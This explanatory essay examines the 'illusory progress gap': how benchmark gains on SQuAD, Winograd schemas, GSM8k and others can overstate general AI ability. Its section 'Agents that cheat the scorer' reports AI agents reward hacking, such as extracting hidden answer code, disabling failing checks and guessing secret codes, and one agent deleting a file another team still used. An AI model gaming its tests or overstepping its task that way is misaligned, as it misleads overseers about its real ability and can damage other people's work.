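# The illusory progress gap: mistaking benchmark gains for progress toward general intelligence

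## What is the illusory progress gap, and how does it differ from the two errors named beside it?

The illusory progress gap is the mistake of seeing AI systems improve on easy problems and concluding that the field has moved closer to solving the hard ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis named it in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They describe it in the opening chapter, "Mind the Gap", alongside two related errors, the gullibility gap and the robustness gap, to explain why so many people thought AI was nearer to human intelligence than it was.

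Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University whose machine-learning company Uber bought in 2016. Davis teaches at the same university and specialises in commonsense reasoning, the everyday inferences that people make without noticing. They finished *Rebooting AI* in January 2019, and Pantheon published it that September. In an interview two months later, InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they said they wanted to tell readers which of AI's achievements were real and which were hype. They also wanted to argue that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large data sets, would not lead to human-level AI. The illusory progress gap does not depend on that forecast about one technology. Someone can hold that a win at chess is weak evidence of general ability and still expect deep learning to produce human-level AI eventually.

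A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing Go or transcribing speech. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each one. Marcus and Davis also call it "broad" intelligence. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (Wolff, 2020) quotes a passage in which they describe it as adapting flexibly to an open-ended world.

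That description rests on a distinction between closed and open systems. Chess is closed because its rules are fixed and every situation that can arise is a legal arrangement of the pieces. City driving is open because nobody can list in advance what may turn up in the road. Marcus and Davis regard the ability to cope with open systems as "the key to moving the whole field forward", a line quoted in the New York Journal of Books review of *Rebooting AI*.

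### Three errors about one machine

Marcus and Davis call the distance between ambition and reality in AI the "AI Chasm", and each of the three gaps is a way of underestimating it.

The illusory progress gap is a misjudgment of whether AI is advancing toward general intelligence and how far it has come. To extrapolate from success in one aspect of cognition to success in all of them, they write, "is to succumb to the illusion of progress". Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, gives the example of a robot that learns to climb a set of stairs in a laboratory. However many obstacles its developers train it to avoid there, an ordinary house will contain others, and the robot may face situations it was never trained for, such as a staircase on fire.

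In this definition, "easy" has to mean easy for machines, but people tend to judge difficulty by what is hard for people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats this as a fallacy in its own right in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She cites Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is comparatively easy to give a computer adult-level performance at checkers but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. Marcus replied that charades, which children play without study, is a good deal harder for an AI system. An observer who ranks problems by human effort will therefore place Go among the hardest problems and suppose that everything ranked below it is within reach.

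The gullibility gap concerns what kind of thing people take a machine to be. People evolved among other people, and they readily credit a machine with human-like thought when it behaves in human-like ways. In *Forget the Robot Apocalypse, Focus on Building More Useful AI*, Marcus described the gap to Violante as a tendency to ascribe intelligence from tiny samples, such as a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot. He also gave the example of a driver who sees a car steer itself on a highway and assumes it is safe on residential roads in bad weather. That example is also close to the robustness gap, and the two gaps are not perfectly distinct.

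The robustness gap is an error about reliability. Developers find a method that works some of the time and assume that a little more effort and data will make it work all of the time. But the remaining failures are often unusual cases that no amount of ordinary data covers. Wolff reproduces the AI researcher Stuart Russell's account of Google's early driverless cars, whose engineers found themselves adding new rules every day. They might have no rule for a little girl riding her bicycle the wrong way around a traffic circle, so they would add one, and then some other situation would come along.

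Suppose a chatbot scores 90 percent on a multiple-choice medical licensing exam. An observer who falls into the gullibility gap reads its fluent, sympathetic explanations and concludes that it understands illness as a doctor does, and perhaps even that it cares about the patient. An observer who falls into the illusory progress gap concludes instead that AI must now be most of the way to an artificial physician, because the exam is hard for human doctors. But the exam's writers have already chosen the relevant facts for each question and made sure that one of the listed answers is right. In a clinic, the patient may leave out the important symptom, and the doctor has no list of answers to choose from.

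The robustness gap shows up when a hospital tries the chatbot on real cases. Suppose it gives sound advice in 95 consultations out of 100, and the hospital's managers assume that next year's version will handle the other five. It may not if those five patients have rare combinations of diseases.

A person can make any one of these mistakes without the others. An engineer who thinks the chatbot has no inner life may still believe the exam result means an artificial physician is close. Quartz's *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, which Marcus and Davis adapted from the book, includes a question to guard against each error, although they don't match the questions to the errors themselves. They advise readers to avoid gullibility by stripping away the rhetoric and asking what the system did. Readers can check for illusory progress by asking how far success at the particular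 task takes anyone toward genuine AI. They can check for robustness by asking whether the system would work as well on other data without massive retraining, since a car that learned to drive by day might fail at night or in snow.

In each case the fault lies in the inference. The conclusion could still turn out true, on better evidence than an exam score.

### Watson, from the quiz show to the cancer ward

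The book's main example is Watson, IBM's question-answering system. Marcus tells its origin story in a podcast from Aventine. In 2004 the IBM executive Charles Lickel was in a restaurant when he noticed a crowd around the televisions, watching Ken Jennings, whose winning streak on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* would reach 74 games. IBM had got a lot of publicity when its computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Lickel wondered whether a machine could win at *Jeopardy!* too.

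On the show, contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer and name the person, place or thing that the clue describes. An IBM team under David Ferrucci built Watson to do this in stages. The program first analysed the clue to work out what type of answer it needed, such as a city or a president. It then searched a stored library of text for passages that shared the clue's key terms and extracted many candidate answers from them. Separate routines rated each candidate, for instance by how well it fitted the required type, how well the dates agreed and how closely the passage's wording matched the clue. A statistical model trained on old *Jeopardy!* questions combined these ratings into a single confidence score for each candidate. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the highest score was high enough.

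None of this required a model of the world the clues describe. According to getAbstract's summary of the book, 95 percent of Watson's answers came from scanning Wikipedia. That is a sensible strategy for a quiz whose answers are nearly always the names of well-documented things, but it is specific to such quizzes.

In February 2011 Watson beat Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter, in a televised match that Deloitte later said set the stage for the AI revival of the 2010s. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. It made one famous blunder, answering "Toronto" in a final round under the heading "U.S. Cities". The program gave category headings little weight. Watson had bet only $947 before seeing the clue, as the rules require, so the mistake barely affected its total. A viewer who looked only at the score would have seen a crushing win and missed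 the odd error.

IBM presented the win as the start of something much larger. Mitchell quotes its description of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing", along with an executive's claim that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds. She calls words like "read" "wishful mnemonics", the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term for names of a program's operations that presuppose the human ability in question. So the gullibility gap also played a part in the Watson story.

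Cancer care became the most prominent use of Watson. From 2012 IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York on a system to recommend treatments, and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a separate Watson project. A University of Texas System audit in late 2016 found that MD Anderson had spent more than $62 million on its project, and the hospital had never used the tool to treat patients. In July 2018 the health-news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by the Sloan Kettering product. Its training had relied on a small number of cases invented by the hospital's doctors instead of real patient records. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

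The case is good evidence that the *Jeopardy!* win was a poor guide to performance in oncology. A cancer patient's record is incomplete and full of abbreviations, the relevant trials may conflict, and no encyclopedia entry holds the answer, so skill at matching a clue to a title was of limited use. But the failure had other causes too. The Texas audit examined contracts and spending and did not judge the science, and it noted that MD Anderson had switched to a new patient record system that the pilot did not work with. The documents in the STAT report concerned test cases, and STAT did not report that the bad advice had harmed anyone. IBM had also used the Watson name for a family of products, so the quiz champion and the cancer adviser were different programs. This weakens the case as a controlled test of transfer, but it makes the mistake easier to see, because the name carried over to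 the clinic more completely than anything else did.

### Why Go is a special kind of problem

Marcus and Davis thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, could follow a similar path. Nobody disputes that the win was a technical feat. Marcus and Davis object that Go players can always see the whole board, while in most real situations people act on noisy and incomplete information.

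Go is also closed, and its rules, they note, have not changed in 2,500 years. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaGo could play against itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time. A hospital can't generate practice patients that way. A method that depends on unlimited, perfectly scored practice may therefore excel at Go but fail where such practice isn't available.

Hidden information and openness are separate properties, and poker has only the first. Players cannot see each other's cards, but the rules are as fixed as those of Go. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker, so hidden information alone did not prevent a program from winning. The openness of the real world seems to matter more, because a programmer can represent uncertainty about a known set of cards far more easily than uncertainty about what might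 happen next in a street.

### The monkey and the moon

The idea is much older than the book. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, wrote of a "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus defined it as the belief that AI research has moved since its earliest days along "a continuum at the end of which is AI". If that were true, even a tiny improvement to a program would bring the goal nearer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

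The comparison works because the monkey does get a few metres closer to the moon. A plot of its altitude would show a rising line, but its method can't take it past the top of the tree. Marcus and Davis make nearly the same point when they warn that AI may be stuck at a "local maximum", a mathematical term for a point higher than everything immediately around it, even though there are higher points elsewhere.

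In 2021, Mitchell restated the fallacy as the assumption that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". She listed it first among four fallacies that she thinks make AI forecasts too confident. Her examples include Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. Admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was described as a "step toward general intelligence". She also reports that Dreyfus considered common sense the unexpected obstacle on this supposed continuum. Marcus and Davis agree, and told InfoQ that AI programs will need built-in knowledge of time, space and causality before they can acquire common sense.

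The monkey analogy is persuasive because everybody already knows that climbing trees does not lead to the moon, but people still dispute whether the present method in AI leads to its goal. An example in Mitchell's own history complicates the analogy. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. That was an absurd account of what the machine could do, but Mitchell also describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. It was therefore a first step towards something considerable, though the 1958 demonstration gave nobody good grounds for knowing that.

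A milder reading of the fallacy avoids the difficulty. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, an online reply to Mitchell, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but attributes it to researchers fitting their methods closely to particular tasks. This makes an advance appear to have required more insight than it did, and researchers then expect the same pace to continue when they should expect diminishing returns. On this view, narrow progress may well lead toward general ability, but each advance is a smaller step than it appears.

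Marcus and Davis's definition is compatible with either reading, which is one thing they add to Dreyfus. They can say that people mistake progress on easy problems for progress on hard ones without denying that a continuum exists, because they claim only that a gain on the easy problem doesn't measure the gain on the hard one. They also separate this mistake from the other two, while people who talk about AI "hype" tend to combine all three. They share Dreyfus's distrust of first steps but are optimistic about the long term. When InfoQ asked them about it, they answered that "the sky's the limit" and spoke of programs that could read and understand the entire web.

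## How can a benchmark score rise without a matching rise in general ability?

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on a reading test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Alibaba's system scored 82.44 and Microsoft's 82.650, compared with 82.304 for humans. Marcus and Davis open *Rebooting AI* with this episode. Some of the headlines were bold, including Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and SiliconANGLE's *Thanks to Alibaba and Microsoft, AI can now beat humans at reading* (2018).

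SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every answer is a phrase in the paragraph. eWeek's *Microsoft's AI Sets New Machine Reading Comprehension Record* (2018) reported that Microsoft's figure was for "Exact Match", the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer. A system could produce a matching answer with what Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) called "a single cut and paste".

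The human score was also an odd target. SQuAD's developers collected it to find badly worded questions, not to measure how well people can read. The people who supplied it had about 24 seconds per question and earned around six cents per answer. Asked about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one person wrote "Edinburgh" and two wrote "Scottish Parliament building". The disagreement lowered the human score, though nobody had misread the paragraph.

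### Reading without inference

Even with a better human baseline, SQuAD would have been easier than ordinary reading. One of its creators told the Verge at the time that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

In their fourth chapter, *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?*, Marcus and Davis use a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy* to show what is missing. A boy named Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a pocketbook, and Mr. Thompson jumps and slaps a hand to his pocket. To explain his reaction, a reader has to work out that he believed the pocketbook was in his pocket, began to doubt it and felt for it. No phrase in the passage contains that answer, so SQuAD could not include a question of this kind.

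In November 2018 they gave the story to a leading model on the Allen Institute for AI's website, with four simpler questions. It got two right. When asked who had found the pocketbook, it named Mr. Thompson, who had lost it. The example shows how a SQuAD score could have climbed to 100 without any improvement in the kind of inference that stories require. But four questions about one story can't measure anything precisely, and today's language models answer such questions easily.

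### The wrong quarterback

A system might not even have the narrower skill a test seems to require. Six months before the headlines, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) investigated whether SQuAD systems were using shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that lets a system answer a benchmark's questions correctly without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. On SQuAD, a system could look for a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date, close to words from the question.

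Jia and Liang ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Their program first altered the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then chose a fake answer, "Central Park", and combined the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For each question, the researchers tried up to five approved sentences and kept the one that lowered the model's score the most.

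Researchers tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions, before and after adding a distracting sentence to the passage that accompanied each question. The average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. One model had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name and "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

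Using the worst of five sentences makes the test harder for anyone, and people's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5. A single approved sentence chosen at random gives a fairer comparison. People then lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost almost 29 on average.

The results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the progress on SQuAD was real. The weakest system, a simple statistical baseline, scored 50.4 on the ordinary test and 23.2 with the most damaging sentences. The system with the highest ordinary score got 81.1 and 39.4. Its lead over the baseline was 31 points on the ordinary test but 16 on the harder version, so the real improvement was about half as large as the benchmark gain. The ranking also changed, with a system that scored 69.3 on the ordinary test doing better on the harder version than one that scored 80.1.

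The sixteen systems did not include Alibaba's and Microsoft's record-breaking 2018 systems, so the experiment is evidence about the test more than about those two. Its figures also don't apply to current language models, which have a different design and far more training. But the reason ordinary testing missed the problem still holds. Researchers usually set aside some of a data set's questions for the test and train systems on the rest. A shortcut that works on the training questions will generally work on the test questions too, because both come from the same source.

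### What a pass is worth

When systems can pass a test by using shortcuts, a pass is weaker evidence of general ability. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a system has general reading ability. Suppose a system with that ability passes a certain test 90 percent of the time, and a system without it passes 70 percent of the time by using shortcuts. A pass should then raise the observer's estimate only from 20 percent to about 24 percent.

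Out of 100 such systems, 20 have the ability, and 18 of those pass. The other 80 lack it, and 56 of them pass anyway. So 74 systems pass, and only 18 of them can read in the general sense:

18 / (18 + 56) ≈ 24 percent

The pass raises the observer's probability from 20 percent to 24 percent. If shortcuts worked only 10 percent of the time, 8 of the 80 would pass, and the probability would be 18 / (18 + 8), or about 69 percent.

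Systems with the ability do equally well in both cases. The whole difference comes from how easily a system without the ability can pass, which determines how strongly a score counts as evidence of the ability. The test's difficulty for people is not part of the calculation.

Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it. Only 2 of the 20 able systems fail, along with 24 of the others, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has the ability from 20 percent to about 8. A benchmark full of shortcuts can therefore help rule out an ability even when passing it is almost no evidence of that ability.

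Real abilities come in degrees, and nobody knows these percentages for a real benchmark. But researchers can try to find out how high a system can score without the ability, as Jia and Liang did.

### Questions the model has seen before

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also published. Test questions or answers can therefore end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model can then score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

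To measure the effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned a new version of GSM8k for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM8k is a popular test of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and the researchers kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

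The comparison is valid only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers tested both sets on people. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst models did 8 percent worse on GSM1k, a new test written to match the difficulty of GSM8k, than on GSM8k itself. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8k.

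The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems, so these models did have some of the ability that contamination had exaggerated.

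Those tests date from the spring and summer of 2024. If the explanation based on ability is right, contamination should matter even less for today's models on school arithmetic. It could still matter a lot on problems at the limit of a model's ability, where the model might fail without a remembered answer. A fresh copy like GSM1k can detect only inflation from contamination, because it keeps the original's format and models can still use any shortcuts in it.

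### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can also raise a score by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its questions change constantly, so nobody can memorise them. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

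The best score from many tries is misleading even when nobody cheats. The weak system in the calculation above had a 10 percent chance of passing the stricter test. With 27 independent tries, it would have a 94 percent chance of passing at least once. The real effect is smaller because versions of one model resemble each other and the Arena gives ratings instead of passes, but picking the best version still inflates the score.

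The companies that tested most also received more data. The Arena showed users proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave the companies behind them more examples of what its users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that even limited extra data could bring relative gains of up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same sort of prompts. This is good evidence that a model can learn to suit the Arena's prompts and users, but it doesn't measure how much any company's published rating overstated its model's ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, which is plausible but hard to establish from data about access.

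Leading models showed little sign of overfitting in the GSM1k study, but picking the best-scoring of many versions can still inflate their scores, because large companies can afford to build and test dozens.

Selection can also happen across a whole field without anyone hiding a result. When many researchers compete on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise its score and drop the others. Over the years, the remaining techniques come to fit that benchmark particularly well.

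### Agents that cheat the scorer

Many newer benchmarks test agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent that can edit files and run programs may be able to interfere with its own test and pass the automatic check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour that gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Faisal also reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The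 seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

These rates describe a tendency, and they can't be subtracted from a model's score on some other benchmark. Gray Swan's definition also covers misbehaviour that has little to do with scores. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

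METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, shows more clearly how far cheating can distort a measurement. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Among other tricks, GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code that described an expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

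The effect of cheating is sometimes smaller. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations in 2025 and found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests on 5 of 498 software-repair tasks without a genuine fix, for instance by disabling the failing check, which added about one percentage point to its score. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess the secret codes in a set of hacking challenges, but none succeeded.

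In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that every model it checked had attempted to cheat on its hacking tests, but that the rate of cheating had no clear relation to capability. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, so it is possible to get a score that isn't inflated by cheating, though this takes more work than automatic scoring.

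How often a model cheats depends on the circumstances as well as the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. A model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios could therefore cheat much more often elsewhere.

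In the extreme case, a program with no ability at all can get a perfect score. According to Tech and Finance Blog's *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026*, a Berkeley group built a program that exploits flaws in how benchmarks are scored. It scored 100 percent on five popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, without solving a single task, and most of its runs never used a language model. The group did not accuse current leaders of doing this. But if a benchmark has such a flaw, even a perfect score isn't evidence of ability until someone has checked how the system got it.

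### Construct validity

Psychologists test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They have long described the general problem in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school maths problems, and the metric is whether the final number matches. For SQuAD, the equivalents would be reading comprehension, picking a phrase from a paragraph, and an exact match with a reference answer. A benchmark can go wrong when its task leaves out most of the phenomenon, as SQuAD's did, or when a model can satisfy the metric without performing the task, as an agent does when it disables a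 failing check.

Psychologists also distinguish several kinds of evidence for validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon. It has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere. Watson's quiz score, for example, did not predict its performance in cancer care. A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't rise with abilities it was not meant to measure, such as skill at following a strict answer format.

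Bean and colleagues used a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmarks whose authors defined what they were measuring, 47.8 percent used a contested definition. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so many reported leads could be noise.

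The other 46.6 percent weren't necessarily invalid, since a good test can come with a poor justification. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review. Still, it suggests that benchmark developers often leave readers to work out what a score shows about ability.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, despite some contamination, but they have more doubts about using it as a test of "logical reasoning". The same score can therefore be sound evidence that a model can do school maths and weak evidence that it can reason logically. The illusory progress gap arises largely because people move from the narrower claim to the broader one without noticing.

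Popular benchmarks can make that harder to notice by changing what the name of a task means. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 language-technology practitioners, most of them academics, about eight common tasks, and found that they disagreed about how clearly the field had defined each one. Subramonian and colleagues also argue that SQuAD shifted researchers' idea of "question answering" from open-ended searching for information to answering questions about a given passage. The 2018 systems were very good at question answering in the newer sense, but newspaper readers had no way of knowing that the meaning had changed.

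## Have the gains since 2019 refuted Marcus and Davis?

*Rebooting AI* makes two claims that people often judge together. The first is that success on a narrow task is weak evidence of general understanding, and it has held up well since 2019. The second is a forecast that deep learning from large data sets will not lead to human-level AI, which Marcus and Davis told InfoQ would need "a quite different approach". That forecast looks much weaker than it did, although no result has strictly refuted it.

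To refute the inference claim, someone would have to show that narrow scores reliably predict broad ability. Better systems alone don't show that. Deep Blue's win at chess in 1997 was poor evidence that general intelligence was near, and it would still have been poor evidence if general intelligence had arrived in 1998. The forecast is easier to refute, because a single human-level system built with deep learning would be enough.

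Marcus and Davis also explained the forecast to InfoQ. Deep learning works well, they said, when developers have or can create an immense amount of training data for a task and later cases are much like the training cases. It works poorly when data are scarce or circumstances change. The best test of the forecast is therefore whether deep-learning systems can do things that have no close match in their training data.

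### Stories and paraphrases

The plainest account in Rebooting AI of what machines could not do is in its chapter on reading. Marcus and Davis tried a model on the story of Almanzo and the lost wallet, and it got two of four questions wrong, answering "counted the money" when asked what was in the pocketbook. The book also lists harder questions that Marcus and Davis thought no AI at the time could reliably answer, such as whether Mr. Thompson knew, before Almanzo spoke, that he had lost his wallet.

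They also tried Talk to Books, a Google tool that searched 100,000 books for the sentences closest in meaning to a question. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of the twenty results correctly identified Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", only two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", Judas no longer appeared in the results.

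Today's language models answer all of these questions easily, and a change of wording like that no longer causes errors. A right answer about Almanzo is weak evidence by itself, because the story and the questions have been in print since 2019 and may have been in a model's training data. But anyone can write a variation. Marcus and Davis suggested one in which Almanzo finds his own grandmother's wallet, so readers would not expect Mr. Thompson to be so alarmed. Current models can usually handle that sort of change too, so memorization is not a good explanation of their answers.

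Marcus and Davis left open the possibility that machines could learn to read in this way, but they expected it to take a different kind of system, with basic knowledge of the world built in. Language models acquired the skill mostly by training on text, which counts against their forecast.

### The pronoun test

Davis had a large part in a more systematic test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after an example in Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis. The test consists of pronoun puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase.

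A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ by a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. The tester picks one sentence of the pair at random and offers two possible answers. A rule such as always choosing the most recent noun will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it does no better than chance. Levesque also ruled out puzzles that word association could solve. A sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus "because it was going so fast" does not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People get about 95 percent of the puzzles right.

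Davis wrote most of the original collection of Winograd schemas, at about three an hour. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports most of the later scores, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports the 2018 score.

| Date | Puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems, in a competition | 58% |
| 2018 | The 285 original sentences | 57.1% |
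| May 2019 | 273 of the original sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | A related set, in a different format | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | 273 of the original sentences | 90.1% |

*Rebooting AI* came out in September 2019, just before the last of these results. In an InfoQ interview that November, Marcus and Davis illustrated common sense with a pronoun puzzle, "Paul emailed George and he answered immediately".

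Marcus and Davis both co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which concludes that AI had beaten the test without achieving common sense. Kocijan and colleagues think the test's designers wrongly assumed that, because people seem to use common sense to work out what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, a machine would have to do the same. Language models instead solved the puzzles by learning patterns from vast amounts of text and, in many cases, training further on similar puzzles. The puzzles also tested a narrow range of common sense. Only one required reasoning about what one person thinks another person believes, and they hardly touched on crafts or farming.

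Some of the puzzles were also faulty. A model could solve 37 of the 273 by word association, including one about whether a roof or a fallen tree needed to be "repaired". This flaw can't explain much of the final score. Even if the November 2019 model got all 37 right, it must have answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89 percent. Kocijan and colleagues cite better evidence from Yanai Elazar and others, who tightened the format, training and scoring and found that the models did significantly worse. But Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that those models were trained specifically for such tasks, so the result does not carry over to later models without that training.

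The episode strongly supports the inference claim, partly because the test's own designers had made the mistake. They had believed that a system able to solve the puzzles would open the way to machines with abilities "considered unique to human intelligence". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that people would find clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could crack the test, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, built the first system that did much better than chance.

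However, the same paper now gives some reason to doubt the forecast. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test of common sense might be to read a long document and answer free-form questions about it, or to carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely, though they still make mistakes. These abilities are much harder to explain as a trick for resolving pronouns.

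### Hand-picked failures and moving goalposts

The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho had a different complaint about the book's evidence. In *a short note on “Rebooting AI” by Marcus & Davis*, he divided the failures the book describes into those that researchers had already reported and those that Marcus and Davis had found by playing with products and demos. He found some of their examples refreshing, but was uneasy about basing a scientific argument on "a few manually selected examples". He also thought the book offered no verified way to "reboot" AI and had too many sentences with "seems to" and "will need to".

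Cho's objection does little damage to the inference claim but a lot to the forecast. A few failures on a children's story are enough to refute Fortune's headline that a computer could now read better than people. But they can't show how often a system fails, and they are even weaker evidence of what deep learning could do with ten thousand times the computing power.

Other critics accuse Marcus of changing his tests whenever models pass them. In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton wrote, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, that Marcus had mocked GPT-2 for its arithmetic and GPT-3 for its reasoning, and that GPT-4 had then answered all of his prompts correctly. Newton quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's description of a cycle in which someone, usually Marcus, finds a trivial task that a new model fails and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger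 model then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly less trivial one.

Marcus told Platformer that models often learn the exact examples he publishes but miss slight variations. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he accused Newton of confusing improvement on a specific example with eliminating a general class of errors. He and Davis had written in 2020 that GPT-3 had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Marcus said that nobody had come close to solving any of these problems robustly.

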